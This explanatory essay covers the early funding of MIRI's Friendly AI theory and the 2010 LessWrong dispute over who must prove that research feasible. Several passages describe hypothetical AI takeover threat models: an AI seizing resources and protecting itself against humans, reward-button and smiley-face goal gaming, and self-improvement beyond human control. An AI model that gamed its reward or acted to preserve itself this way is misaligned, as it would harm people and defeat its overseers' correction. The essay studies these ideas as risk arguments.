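# Paying for Friendly AI Theory Before Anyone Knew It Could Work

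## What was Friendly AI research, and what money was it asking for?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and has goals that are good for humans and stay that way. Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, founded a nonprofit to build one in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). During its first decade, the institute began asking donors to fund a mathematical theory of what such a machine should want and how it should reason. Nobody had written such a theory or shown that it was possible to write one. Critics thought the institute should give donors an argument that it was possible before taking their money. Supporters replied that the only way to find out was to do the work.

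At first, the institute planned to build the AI itself. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on its early tax forms was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. When it opened for donations in 2001, its announcement, published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as building the "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, that would become the first machine to surpass humans. Staff started on a programming language for the project, Flare, but dropped it in 2003. Yudkowsky had already changed his mind in late 2002, when, as he recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he saw that his earlier designs, if they had done anything at all, would have ended in disaster. He decided that he had to admit he was not ready to write code, and that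 his job for now was to complete his map of the problem. By 2010, the institute's official mission began with developing the theory of safe self-improving AI.

### AGI and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The programs of the 2000s were narrower. One played chess better than anybody but could do nothing else. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), an appeal to donors, described AGI as "programs as smart as humans, or smarter". Nobody knew what such a program would look like. The institute's researchers expected the first one to resemble an artificial baby that people would have to raise and teach, and they proposed adapting human IQ tests to measure it. The request for funds relied mainly on the premise that somebody would build AGI sooner or later, whether or not the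 institute did. The theory therefore had to be ready before then, though nobody knew when that would be.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own intelligence and then use the gain to find further improvements, a process called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount his proposal in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give a second reason to expect rapid change. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software proves very hard to write, then once the software works there will be enough computing power to run a huge population of copies, each perhaps thousands of times faster than a human mind. They also argue that almost any final goal, even solving a mathematics problem, gives a machine reason to gather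 resources and protect itself, so it would compete with people for the resources they live on. The remedy Muehlhauser and Helm discuss is to give the AI our goals before it improves beyond our control. All of this was argument rather than observation. Self-improving AI has since become a practical concern, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has started a project to write risk guidance for developers of such systems.

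### Why not just tell it what to do?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendliness by behaviour. A Friendly AI makes real-world plans and acts to benefit humans and avoid harming them, both at the level of ability where it can make such plans and at every higher level. The requirement to stay Friendly at every higher level is the demanding one, because it rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed.

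Yudkowsky also wanted designers to be conservative in the engineer's sense. A conservative engineer designing a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, while a conservative forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic. For Friendly AI, this meant planning for a leap to superintelligence within weeks or hours, with no human input while the AI rewrote itself and no chance to repair a fatal mistake.

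A list of rules does badly under those assumptions. Yudkowsky divided the problem into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn what is right) and structure (building one that wants to learn it). He thought structure was the part specific to Friendly AI, because any AI clever enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. A list of prohibitions supplies only content. The people who write it will make mistakes, and an AI without the right structure has no reason to help correct them. Since programmer error is nearly certain, he concluded that nobody could argue that Friendly AI was feasible, even in theory, without first showing that some architecture recovers from such errors. The institute had therefore published a test of feasibility nine years before the 2010 forum dispute over who had to argue the case.

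Training an AI by reward runs into a related difficulty. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that is rewarded when users press a button to show that it has pleased them. Such an AI might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of total reward. Another AI, trained to make people smile, might achieve its goal by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Each AI pursues the goal its makers specified, but that goal leaves out nearly everything they cared about.

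An AI that does what it is told can still fail to help, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, believing the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing him box A follows his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his *volition*, and proposed that a superintelligence should start from the volition of humankind as a whole. He named this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured further together. The AI would act where those extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge.

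Yudkowsky used three terms to describe an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable it becomes, *muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement is not a majority vote. It should also take less agreement to stop something than to make it happen. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young Friendly AI calls a programmer or shuts itself down instead of guessing.

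This is far from a specification. Yudkowsky called the three quantities ad hoc, and he described the procedure for getting Fred's volition from his brain state as "something complicated".

### The mathematics the institute wanted

The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a research programme that a blogger reposted in April of that year, includes an item called "Mathematical Formalization of the 'Friendly AI' Concept". According to this item, researchers need a mathematical definition of ethical behaviour for an AI before they can prove theorems about its ethics, and finding that definition is a hard research problem in itself.

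Yudkowsky hoped to prove a theorem about the AI's program, not about the outside world, because proving that the future would go well would require a mathematical model of more or less everything. The theorem would show that the AI has a property *P*. An AI has *P* if it tries to maximize a given goal function in light of its beliefs and changes its own code only in ways that preserve *P*. Much of the difficulty comes from the self-reference in this definition, because the AI has to reason reliably about a successor that may be smarter than it is.

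To get there the institute thought it needed, among other things, a new decision theory. The standard theory scores each available action *a* by its expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome given the action, and *U(o)* is its value. The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Here the agent doing the arithmetic is a fixed point outside the problem. For an AI that can rewrite itself, one of the available actions is to replace the procedure that does the arithmetic, and scoring that action means predicting what the replacement will choose later on. The Singularity Institute held that existing theory had little to offer for software that regularly makes such decisions. It called the missing piece reflective decision theory.

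Friendly AI research also needed a precise account of human values. The leading candidate was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and the programme called for stating formally the conditions under which a population's CEV exists at all, since people's extrapolated wishes might not converge. Its stated reason for formalizing CEV was that no one could assess whether the idea was practical until that was done. On this view the mathematics was the feasibility study, and it would make little sense to ask for the study's result before paying for it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom later described the same need in terms closer to economics, asking how to extract a coherent utility function from inconsistent human behaviour.

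Another problem was how to keep an AI's goals fixed as it improved itself. Giving it the goal of preserving its goals is not enough, because it may still misjudge what rewriting itself will do. According to the programme, nobody had seriously investigated what else was needed. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that an AI's goals refer to things in its model of the world, which changes as it learns. A goal about "people" may no longer refer to anything if the AI's improved physics contains only particles and fields.

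In 2004, Yudkowsky called preserving a well-specified goal "relatively straightforward" in theory, and said the real difficulty was choosing a goal that would not wipe out humanity. The institute later described goal stability as a deep mathematical issue. If estimates within one small institute could differ that much, donors and critics had little basis for judging how hard the work would be.

Three of the programme's eight research areas were theory. The rest included a simulated 3D world for testing AIs, a version of the constructed language Lojban for talking to them, and operating systems with proofs of correctness.

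### Where the money went

The institute raised much of its money through matching drives, in which large donors matched what others gave up to a limit. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal, backed a $100,000 drive in the winter of 2005–06 and a $400,000 drive in 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described the second as funding research into "safe, stable self-improving systems". The December 2009 drive offered $100,000 in matching funds and let donors choose a particular grant proposal to support. According to the final tally in *The last days of the Singularity Challenge* (2010), $78,455 of the $100,000 from donors went instead to the general fund, which paid for core staff, visiting fellows and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

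The clearest view of the budget comes from rough figures that Jasen Murray and others at the institute gave Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, when he interviewed them in February 2011.

| Item | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
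| Anna Salamon, research fellow | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 if it ran all year |
| All spending | $500,000 |

Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000. The Summit brought in slightly more than it cost. The fellows mostly worked for room and board, and a few people also received $1,500 a month.

The budget had no separate line for theory, but the staff described what everyone was doing. Yudkowsky, the institute's main theorist, was writing two books on rationality. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to place the institute's ideas in academic venues. Vassar was planning an expert panel to sort out the literature on subjects such as diet. The fellows were "modeling friendliness" and, by Murray's account, formalizing a new decision theory, though they also spent time on why humanity has seen no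 sign of alien civilizations. If the entire fellows programme counts as theory and none of the salaries do, theory was a little over a third of spending. That is probably an overestimate, since Murray described the programme mostly as a way to bring in interesting people, whose donations had nearly covered its cost.

*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, found that the institute recorded its payments to Yudkowsky from 2002 to 2005 as grants for AI research. The filings also report a theft of $118,803 in 2009.

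*Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) estimated the cost of a document that would set out the field's unsolved problems clearly enough for academics to read. It would take $40,000 for researchers' hours, two months of Yudkowsky's time (about $13,000 at his 2011 salary) and 150 hours from Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director. Solving the problems would come later and cost more.

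In 2011 the institute was not pressing for a bigger budget, and its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans to do more if they received extra money. They were still laying groundwork. Once that was done and they had the right team, a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year. A donor at that point was paying to keep a small group together, in the expectation that a research programme would grow out of it.

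### Four meanings of "is it feasible?"

Someone who doubted that the theory was feasible might have meant that it was impossible in principle, for example because no definition captures what is good for humans or because no program can prove enough about its successors. In 2006 the AI researcher Shane Legg tried to prove limits on how far anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour by future AIs. The Singularity Institute noted in its programme that his attempt failed, which left open whether such a guarantee was possible.

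Even if a theory exists, the people looking for it may be unable to find it. Most of Karnofsky's doubts were of this kind. He accepted that a Friendly AI would do enormous good if it came before an unfriendly one, but he was far from convinced that the institute had the right team or approach.

Time was a separate worry, because Yudkowsky's 2004 plan required the institute to find the money and the people, solve both AI and Friendly AI, and finish before anyone else built a machine that merely improved itself. Cheaper computing would help competitors, who could search blindly for something that worked, but it would not advance the theory. Legg predicted in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that Friendliness would take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a project that insisted on solving it first would probably lose. Another commenter replied that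 there is no point in building a machine sooner if it destroys you. That is a fair argument against skipping the safety work, but it doesn't refute Legg's prediction.

Legg also objected that people who work on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. A theory might be ready in time but not apply to any AGI that anyone builds. Property *P* presupposes an AI that has a definite goal function and understands its own code, and a proof about such an AI may not hold for other kinds. The institute admitted that the mathematical work on general intelligence, including its own, was not yet connected to practical AGI designs.

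A mathematician who is certain that the theory exists might still decline to donate, expecting somebody else to build AGI first. Donors might also give despite thinking the odds poor on every count, because a few years of work could show whether they were right. These decisions raise two questions that the institute's critics and supporters answered differently: whether anyone must show that a theory is feasible before others spend money on finding it, and if so, whether that job falls to the people asking for the money or to the people who doubt them.

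## Who has to make the case, the people asking for money or the people who doubt them?

In August 2010 a donor to the Singularity Institute, writing as XiXiDu, asked on LessWrong why anyone should believe the institute's claims. LessWrong was a forum that had grown up around Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, XiXiDu (2010) wrote that he could follow much of the institute's reasoning but could not tell whether it rested on anything solid. Its estimates seemed to support one another without any data behind them, and he knew of no outsider who had reviewed them. He called the result a castle in the air. He also wondered why prominent people who had thought about advanced AI, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were not backing the institute.

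More than 500 comments followed. Yudkowsky, who was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit, answered the post point by point and asked other readers to find the links. He said a donor should multiply the value of what each charity is trying to do by the probability that its claims are true, then give everything to the charity with the highest expected value for the next dollar. If XiXiDu found the claims hard to judge, Yudkowsky argued, he should account for that in the probability rather than wait, because "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy". For evidence, Yudkowsky referred him to a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson and to a book on nanotechnology. He thought scientists had little reason to provide outside review, because they would gain no prestige from working through very long arguments.

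Some readers thought XiXiDu had not earned a fuller answer. One commenter said that the institute's work followed from a chain of reasoning that anyone could read, and that a critic should point to a gap in it, because telling the institute to justify itself did not advance the debate. Another commenter, HughRistik, disagreed and argued that anyone who asks for money has to justify the request at several levels of detail and should "be prepared to repeat yourself a lot".

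Yudkowsky had assumed XiXiDu was looking for an excuse not to help, and he apologized when he learned that XiXiDu had donated. An organization with one main theorist cannot answer every sceptic at length, so it has to guess which ones are worth the time, and Yudkowsky guessed wrong about XiXiDu.

### What was obvious to whom

One long exchange was about whether people could work out the theory before anyone built an AGI. An anonymous commenter recalled Shane Legg, who soon co-founded the AI company DeepMind, saying something to the effect that it was not practical to formalize Friendliness before some form of AGI existed. The commenter had not seen a good counterargument from the institute. A regular called wedrifid replied that many arguments against Legg's view came to mind immediately, and that perhaps nobody had written them down because the matter seemed so obvious. Wedrifid agreed that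 somebody should write them down, and asked whether somebody already had.

The anonymous commenter found Legg's conclusion obvious and thought many smart, informed people would agree. If the institute wanted such people to take it seriously, the commenter argued, it had to address the points on which it found the opposite obvious. In the commenter's view, it needed to persuade those who had studied AI enough to hold strong opinions, since everyone else tended to adopt their opinions. XiXiDu was thinking instead of donors like himself. He asked where the donations came from and complained that people told such donors to read all of LessWrong.

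The anonymous commenter then asked wedrifid for reasons to believe that people could formalize Friendliness, and build an AGI based on it, before anyone built another kind. Wedrifid did not believe this. Wedrifid said that the problem was probably too hard and "we're probably all going to die", but that people were even more likely to die if some fool built an AGI without a proven theory.

Legg and wedrifid were calling different things obvious. Legg reportedly claimed that people can't formalize Friendliness first, while wedrifid claimed that they must. If both are right, as they may be, humanity is in serious trouble, but a donor still doesn't know whether giving money to the institute would help.

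A commenter called whpearson tried to state the reasoning on the institute's behalf. If the chance of a good outcome without a formal theory is close to nil, the only hope is to produce the theory in time, however poor the odds. Anyone who rejects that plan therefore has to show that the first AGIs are unlikely to kill everyone. This argument shifts the burden of proof to the doubters by assuming that only a formal theory could work. Whpearson had doubts about a step leading to that assumption, a fast takeoff in which one AI wins everything, and wanted somebody to argue for it properly. The anonymous commenter replied by comparing the odds on each route.

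Another participant, rwallace, said that anyone trying to formalize Friendliness with pen and paper had no more chance of success than the Babylonians had of building their tower up to heaven. He concluded only that anyone who wanted to spend resources on the attempt had to argue for it explicitly.

Xamdam, who supported the institute, replied that its position didn't depend on anything being obvious, because funding the work requires only a reasonable chance that the theory can be finished in time. Dismissing it requires confidence that the theory can't be, which Xamdam thought foolish about something as complicated as the timing of AI research. XiXiDu said that nobody was asking for certainty. Donors had to weigh the chance of success against what the institute asked of them, other possible events that were just as probable, and what the same resources would achieve elsewhere, so he wanted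 the institute to prove the *probability* it claimed. Xamdam answered that no such proof was possible, but that people who can't calculate the odds must still make their best guess at a range.

Xamdam was right that nobody could prove a probability of this sort. But stating the burden of proof in terms of costs shows why he was wrong to see an asymmetry between funding and refusing.

### Courts, debates and donors

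The phrase "burden of proof" comes from law, where it covers both which side loses if the evidence leaves the matter open and how strong the evidence has to be. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. Courts need such rules because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive.

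Debaters use the phrase more loosely. Richard Whately, an English logician of the early nineteenth century, held that existing institutions enjoy a presumption in their favour, so whoever proposes a change must argue for it. The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst held that anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it if asked. When two people advance opposite standpoints, each must defend their own. By that standard, rwallace had to defend the claim that the theory was impossible, and wedrifid had to defend the claim that building an AGI without the theory would be deadlier still. XiXiDu had no claim to defend, because he only said that he couldn't tell.

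Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, two psychologists of reasoning, argued in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007) that people apply the legal idea of a burden of proof too freely to discussion. A court has to act, so it needs a threshold of proof. Many discussions aim only to make people more or less confident of something, and it may not matter whether their confidence passes a threshold. Where a threshold is needed, its height depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be.

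XiXiDu asked in his title whether he should *believe* the institute, and many commenters treated that as the question. Paul Crowley, another commenter, objected when a critic replaced the question of whether the institute was worth donating to with the question of whether to believe everything Yudkowsky had ever said. A donor can give to a project without believing that it will succeed. Rain, who had covered more than 3 per cent of the institute's operating costs that year, thought it "very likely SIAI will fail in their mission in every way". A donor, like a judge, cannot avoid deciding, because keeping the money is also a decision.

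### How sure does a donor have to be?

Let *p* be the probability that acting is right, which for a donor means the probability that the gift achieves what it is for. Let *B* be the net gain from acting if it is right, and *C* the net loss from acting if it is wrong, both measured against not acting. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

$$pB > (1-p)\,C.$$

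Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p(B + C) > C*, so the rule is to act when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+B}.$$

The legal standards fit this formula fairly well. In a civil suit over money, wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying the claimant payment, so *C* equals *B* and the threshold is one half. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes *C* ten times *B*, so the court should convict only if it is more than 91 per cent sure.

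Suppose the institute asks a donor for $500,000, roughly its yearly budget, and the donor thinks a successful theory would be worth $50 million. (These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and most supporters would put the value of success far higher.) The donor loses $500,000 if the work fails, and the net gain is $49.5 million if it succeeds. The threshold probability of success is therefore 0.5/50, or 1 per cent.

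That calculation assumes that the donor would otherwise leave the money in the bank. If another charity could reliably use it to do $2 million worth of good, then a failed gift to the institute costs $2 million and a successful one gains only $48 million. A failed project could also do harm, for instance by spreading ideas that help somebody else build a dangerous AI. In the last row of the table, that harm is valued at $10 million.

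| Assumption | *C* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money would otherwise sit in the bank | $0.5 million | $49.5 million | 1% |
| Another charity would do $2 million of good with it | $2 million | $48 million | 4% |
| As above, and failure also does $10 million of harm | $12 million | $48 million | 20% |

A donor who thinks the project has a 2 per cent chance of working should pay in the first case and refuse in the other two. The first and second rows differ only in what else the money could buy.

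This is where xamdam's reply goes wrong. A donor who refuses at 2 per cent thinks the chance is real but too small for the price, which isn't a confident denial. Both sides need an estimate of *p* and need to know the threshold, but neither needs certainty. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that complaints about thin evidence are much weaker once a person tries to maximize expected utility, because nobody can have laboratory-grade evidence about the far future. That is a good reply to someone who demands proof, but it doesn't help much against a critic posting as multifoliaterose, who answered that the real question was whether the institute had greatly overestimated one of the probabilities.

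### Three ways to place the burden

HughRistik and rwallace both appealed to something like the rule that whoever makes a claim has to support it. The institute claimed that its work could make AI safe, so under this rule it had to argue first. But either side can phrase its position so that the other seems to be making the claim. Yudkowsky did this when he said that most of his predictions were "antipredictions", statements that sound bold but only deny that something special will happen. He argued that most possible artificial minds are not Friendly, so anyone who expects a safe one by default has a claim to defend. The anonymous commenter replied that nobody proposed to pick a mind at random. People would build one, by design or by evolution, and it would be far from random. The two sides disagree about whether an unsafe AI is the default, so a rule that depends on knowing the default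 can't settle the dispute.

Suppose the institute accepted the burden of proof anyway and persuaded everyone that the project had a 3 per cent chance of working. It would have met its duty as the claimant to give reasons, but a donor still wouldn't know whether to give, because 3 per cent is enough in the first row of the table and too little in the second.

A different rule puts the burden on whoever wants to spend scarce money. This suits the situation better, and it still puts the burden on the institute, which was asking for donations and deciding how to use them. But it applies equally to every other charity seeking the same money. Carl Shulman of the institute remarked in the thread that it is silly to give to inefficient charities without thinking and then reject a much better one because it falls short of the best. He asked, "Compared to what better choice?" and wanted all charities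 held to high standards.

XiXiDu had trouble with this question. He mentioned space elevators as a possible rival cause but admitted that he had not looked into them. He added, fairly, that many people said they had compared the options but nobody had published the comparison. Rain said he had made his own choice through a long process of elimination and offered to switch if someone showed him a better path. Another commenter, timtyler, summarized Yudkowsky's pitch as the claim that the world spent less on this problem than on testing lipstick, and thought there was a reasonable case for paying a smart man $80,000 a year to work on it. That pitch does make a comparison, but few donors were choosing between those two options.

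Finally, the burden of proof might fall on *whichever side's mistake would be worse*. Most supporters relied on this rule, whether they stated it or not. Under this rule, critics should have to prove that the work is useless before they advise anyone not to fund it, because everyone may die if they are wrong, while a mistake by the institute's backers would only waste some money.

One weakness of the rule here is that a mistake by the backers might also be catastrophic. In a similar argument that same August on GiveWell's blog (2010), a commenter named Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity that tried to reduce the risk of extinction caused it instead. Crowley replied that a donor doesn't have to be confident that a gift will reduce the risk, and only has to expect a reduction on balance. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires an estimate of the harm as well as the benefit, and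 people disagreed about both. Multifoliaterose thought at the time that the institute was making extinction more likely through the unintended effects of its work, while Rain thought it contributed a little to unfriendly AI and rather more to friendly AI.

The other weakness is that the rule applies equally to other efforts to prevent extinction, such as the programme to stop asteroid strikes that Multifoliaterose suggested. A critic of that programme might also be making a mistake that kills everyone, so under the rule its supporters wouldn't have to prove their case either. The same goes for work on engineered plagues or nuclear war. Severe consequences lower the threshold for giving to any of these causes rather than keeping the money, but they don't help a donor with $1,000 choose among them.

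All three rules fail because donors have a limited budget, whereas a judge can convict every defendant whose guilt is proved. Yudkowsky's advice to give to the charity with the highest marginal expected value takes that limit into account, and it makes the question of who speaks first much less important. Following it requires figures for both the institute and the alternatives. The institute was in the best position to supply its own, which is a practical reason for it to go first.

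### The argument nobody could find

Two months later, Ben Goertzel, an adviser to the institute and an AI researcher with his own AGI project, made the same complaint. People influenced by the institute's views had attacked his project on his blog, and readers then emailed to ask what he thought of those views. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) disputed the view that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race against its will. He accepted that AGI carried significant risks. In the copy republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he says he has no quarrel with the institute's existence or with most of its activities.

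Goertzel's complaint was that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere. He offered to revise his post if someone sent him a link. Meanwhile he put the argument together himself, as an excerpt on LessWrong records:

1. If someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture, it will probably improve itself very rapidly (a "hard takeoff").
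2. The result will probably be a superhuman AGI whose architecture comes from the vast majority of possible mind designs.
3. Minds of that kind do not fit human values, which are complex and fragile, well enough to make people happy or to keep them around.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. He also pointed out that people who spoke of provable safety seldom explained the phrase, which needs explaining because a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions.

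He overstated how little the institute had written. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later series of posts on strategy, lists a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky among the core readings on the danger. In the August thread, a supporter had pointed XiXiDu to a short position paper on the institute's website. Vladimir Nesov, another supporter, called it a good summary but asked whether the site linked to it anywhere, because he had only ever seen the direct address. The paper was not much use to donors if even supporters had trouble finding it on the site.

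Even a perfect version of the Scary Idea would have made only part of the case for funding. It is an argument that the world *needs* a theory of Friendly AI. It doesn't address whether anyone can find one, which Legg and rwallace doubted, or whether the institute was the right group to look.

XiXiDu had asked for the formulas and variables, with a worked example of how someone at the institute had decided to support it. He also wanted a list of the main premises, with references to work by people with no connection to the institute. He asked for an overview for outsiders like Talk.Origins, a website that answers objections to evolution, and for experts to assess the institute's research. On 1 November, three days after Goertzel's post, he published his own, titled *What I would like the SIAI to publish*.

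Some people tried to supply the missing argument. In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's post, one reader said that political parties and companies already chase the wrong targets and nobody can stop them, so a machine smarter than people would be even harder to control. Another asked for this as an essay, ideally as "a piece of SIAI literature". A draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes another complaint from Goertzel, that the institute's circle kept repeating irrelevant statements about random minds when he and others proposed giving an AGI a Friendly-looking goal system and raising it with care. The draft calls this complaint valid and sets out to formalize the argument. In January 2012 the institute's new director, Muehlhauser, discussed the matter publicly with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012)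 begins by listing what they agreed on, including that humans were on a risky course in general.

A later questioner, in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, wanted the institute to go beyond a written argument and publish its reasons for every major strategic decision, along with the measures it used to judge its own projects. The questioner worried that the institute might one day have plenty of money and a capable team, and would then start building a Friendly AI without properly weighing the costs and benefits or reconsidering as it learned more. Publishing its reasons and measures would oblige the institute to keep making its case after the donors had paid.

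## Must a research programme be shown to be feasible before it is funded?

Late in 2010, multifoliaterose, who suspected the institute of overestimating one of its probabilities, posted a narrower objection on LessWrong. He agreed that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable, but as far as he could tell, nobody had divided the job of making one into steps that anyone knew how to start on. He called this kind of division *taskification*, and he didn't see how researchers could make systematic progress without it.

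The idea came from another LessWrong writer, Alicorn, who distinguished tasks from problems. If you want a peanut butter sandwich and have the ingredients, tools and know-how, you have a task. If you have no bread, you have a problem, and treating it like a task will only slow you down. We know that people can turn sandwich-making into a task because they do it every day, but we don't know this about a problem nobody has solved. Mathematics or physics may rule out a solution, or a solution may exist that no human will find. Multifoliaterose regarded taskification, or turning a problem into a task, as necessary but not sufficient for solving it.

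He expected readers to answer that people have often done things that once looked hopeless, such as landing on the moon or working out what distant stars are made of. He replied that we remember these cases because they succeeded. A list of famous successes leaves out most of the failures, so it is a poor basis for judging the odds. He suggested leafing through Richard Guy's *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* to see how common it is for problems to stay unsolved. The ancient Greeks studied perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, and in 2010 mathematicians still didn't know whether there are infinitely many.

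Multifoliaterose thought that building AGI might be more tractable than making it Friendly. He had recently learned about AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers had written a program that approximates it by random sampling, and he could imagine a series of improvements leading from there to something powerful. He could imagine no similar path to Friendliness. An AGI would have to pick out humans as beings that matter, and he didn't see how to start coding that without knowing how the AGI represents anything. Someone would then have to make it Friendly towards them. Relative to the size of the job, he considered Yudkowsky's idea about as developed as Freeman Dyson's proposal to enclose a star in a shell that captures its light.

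He preferred to work towards whole-brain emulation, which means copying the brain of a trustworthy person into software. He quoted Carl Shulman's suggestion that emulated people might control the pace of AI development and spend billions of subjective years designing a safe AI. This plan doesn't break the problem of Friendliness into concrete tasks either, but leaves it to researchers who would have much more time.

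### "Lists of hundreds of problems"

A visiting fellow at the institute replied that people there were already making a roadmap, and had lists of hundreds of problems and possibly relevant fields. Another reader was appalled that the institute was hiding hundreds of subproblems from people who might solve them. The fellow explained that nobody yet knew which of the problems needed solving, or whether the lists stated them correctly. So the lists weren't a taskification, where people know, or at least have some reason to think, that finishing the pieces would finish the job.

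Multifoliaterose was nevertheless encouraged. He doubted the value of researching Friendly AI *without* a taskification, but not the value of researching what a taskification might look like. He therefore disagreed very little with a supporter who wanted to pay a few people to look for one. The institute was slow to publish anything he could have assessed. Two years later, in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, the institute's director admitted that it had not yet explained much of its technical agenda, and added that much of the agenda should stay secret.

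Other commenters proposed their own breakdowns of the problem. One suggested using neuroscience to find out what humans value and how they think about ethics, extrapolating that thinking to an ideal, and giving the ideal to an AGI as its goal. This commenter thought the programme was full of concrete tasks. Another proposed starting with decision theory, working out what information defines a decision problem, learning to extract that information from a human being, and only then writing an efficient program to act on it. Multifoliaterose accepted that people could start on the decision theory but doubted the later stages, and remarked that a research programme is only as strong as its weakest link. He argued that if it were enough for a first step to possibly lead to the goal, solid-state physics would qualify too, because it might lead to cheap technology, then to political calm, then to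 more careful AI projects.

The most popular counterexample was the atomic bomb. One commenter wrote that in 1939 nobody knew whether an atom could be split, and that six years later atomic weapons had killed huge numbers of civilians. But Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and within months physicists knew which measurements to make next, such as how many neutrons each fission releases. The error matters because the work needed to build a bomb was by then well on its way to being a set of specific tasks.

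The example works much better for 1933. Multifoliaterose found that Ernest Rutherford had that year called the hope of useful atomic power "moonshine", while Einstein compared bombarding nuclei to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. Multifoliaterose said this history made him trust expert pessimism less. It should also make a donor less sure that it means much when no path is visible, since one appeared within six years of Rutherford's remark. But the people who found that path were studying what neutrons do to uranium, not designing a bomb. A donor who had set up a bomb institute in 1933 might have done less to hasten the bomb than one who funded nuclear physics.

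### The readiness question

Months earlier, in the August thread, a supporter of the institute had asked multifoliaterose a question that he never fully answered. The supporter was probably Vladimir Nesov. The supporter had advised multifoliaterose to take his complaints to the institute directly, and multifoliaterose credits Nesov with the same advice in another post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*.

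The question was about how to state precisely what humans value, leaving aside how to build an AI. If people aren't ready to work on that problem now but will have to one day, what would show that they had become ready? And how could anyone find out without paying at least a small team to study it? The questioner said they were not asking for a programme as large as string theory.

Multifoliaterose answered that such research was important and probably productive, but that other projects were a better use of money at the margin. The questioner pointed out that this mixed two issues, and that the question had been only about productiveness. In philosophy of science, *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) draws a similar distinction between *absolute* pursuit-worthiness, whether an idea is worth working on at all, and *comparative* pursuit-worthiness, whether it is worth working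 on more than its rivals for the same resources. Multifoliaterose had accepted that the research was worth pursuing in the absolute sense but not in the comparative one. Later in the year of that exchange, he objected more strongly, calling the chance of success "vanishingly small" without a compelling agenda.

The readiness question is worth asking, but it supports a weaker conclusion than seems to have been intended. Outsiders can sometimes judge readiness without joining the research. They can ask whether people in the field agree on what would count as a solution, or whether anyone has solved a smaller version of the problem. For example, we can tell that 1600 was too early for brain surgery on aneurysms without funding a team to find out. And if only the team can tell whether the problem is ripe, donors will have to rely on the judgement of people whose salaries depend on the answer.

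### Working on an idea without believing it

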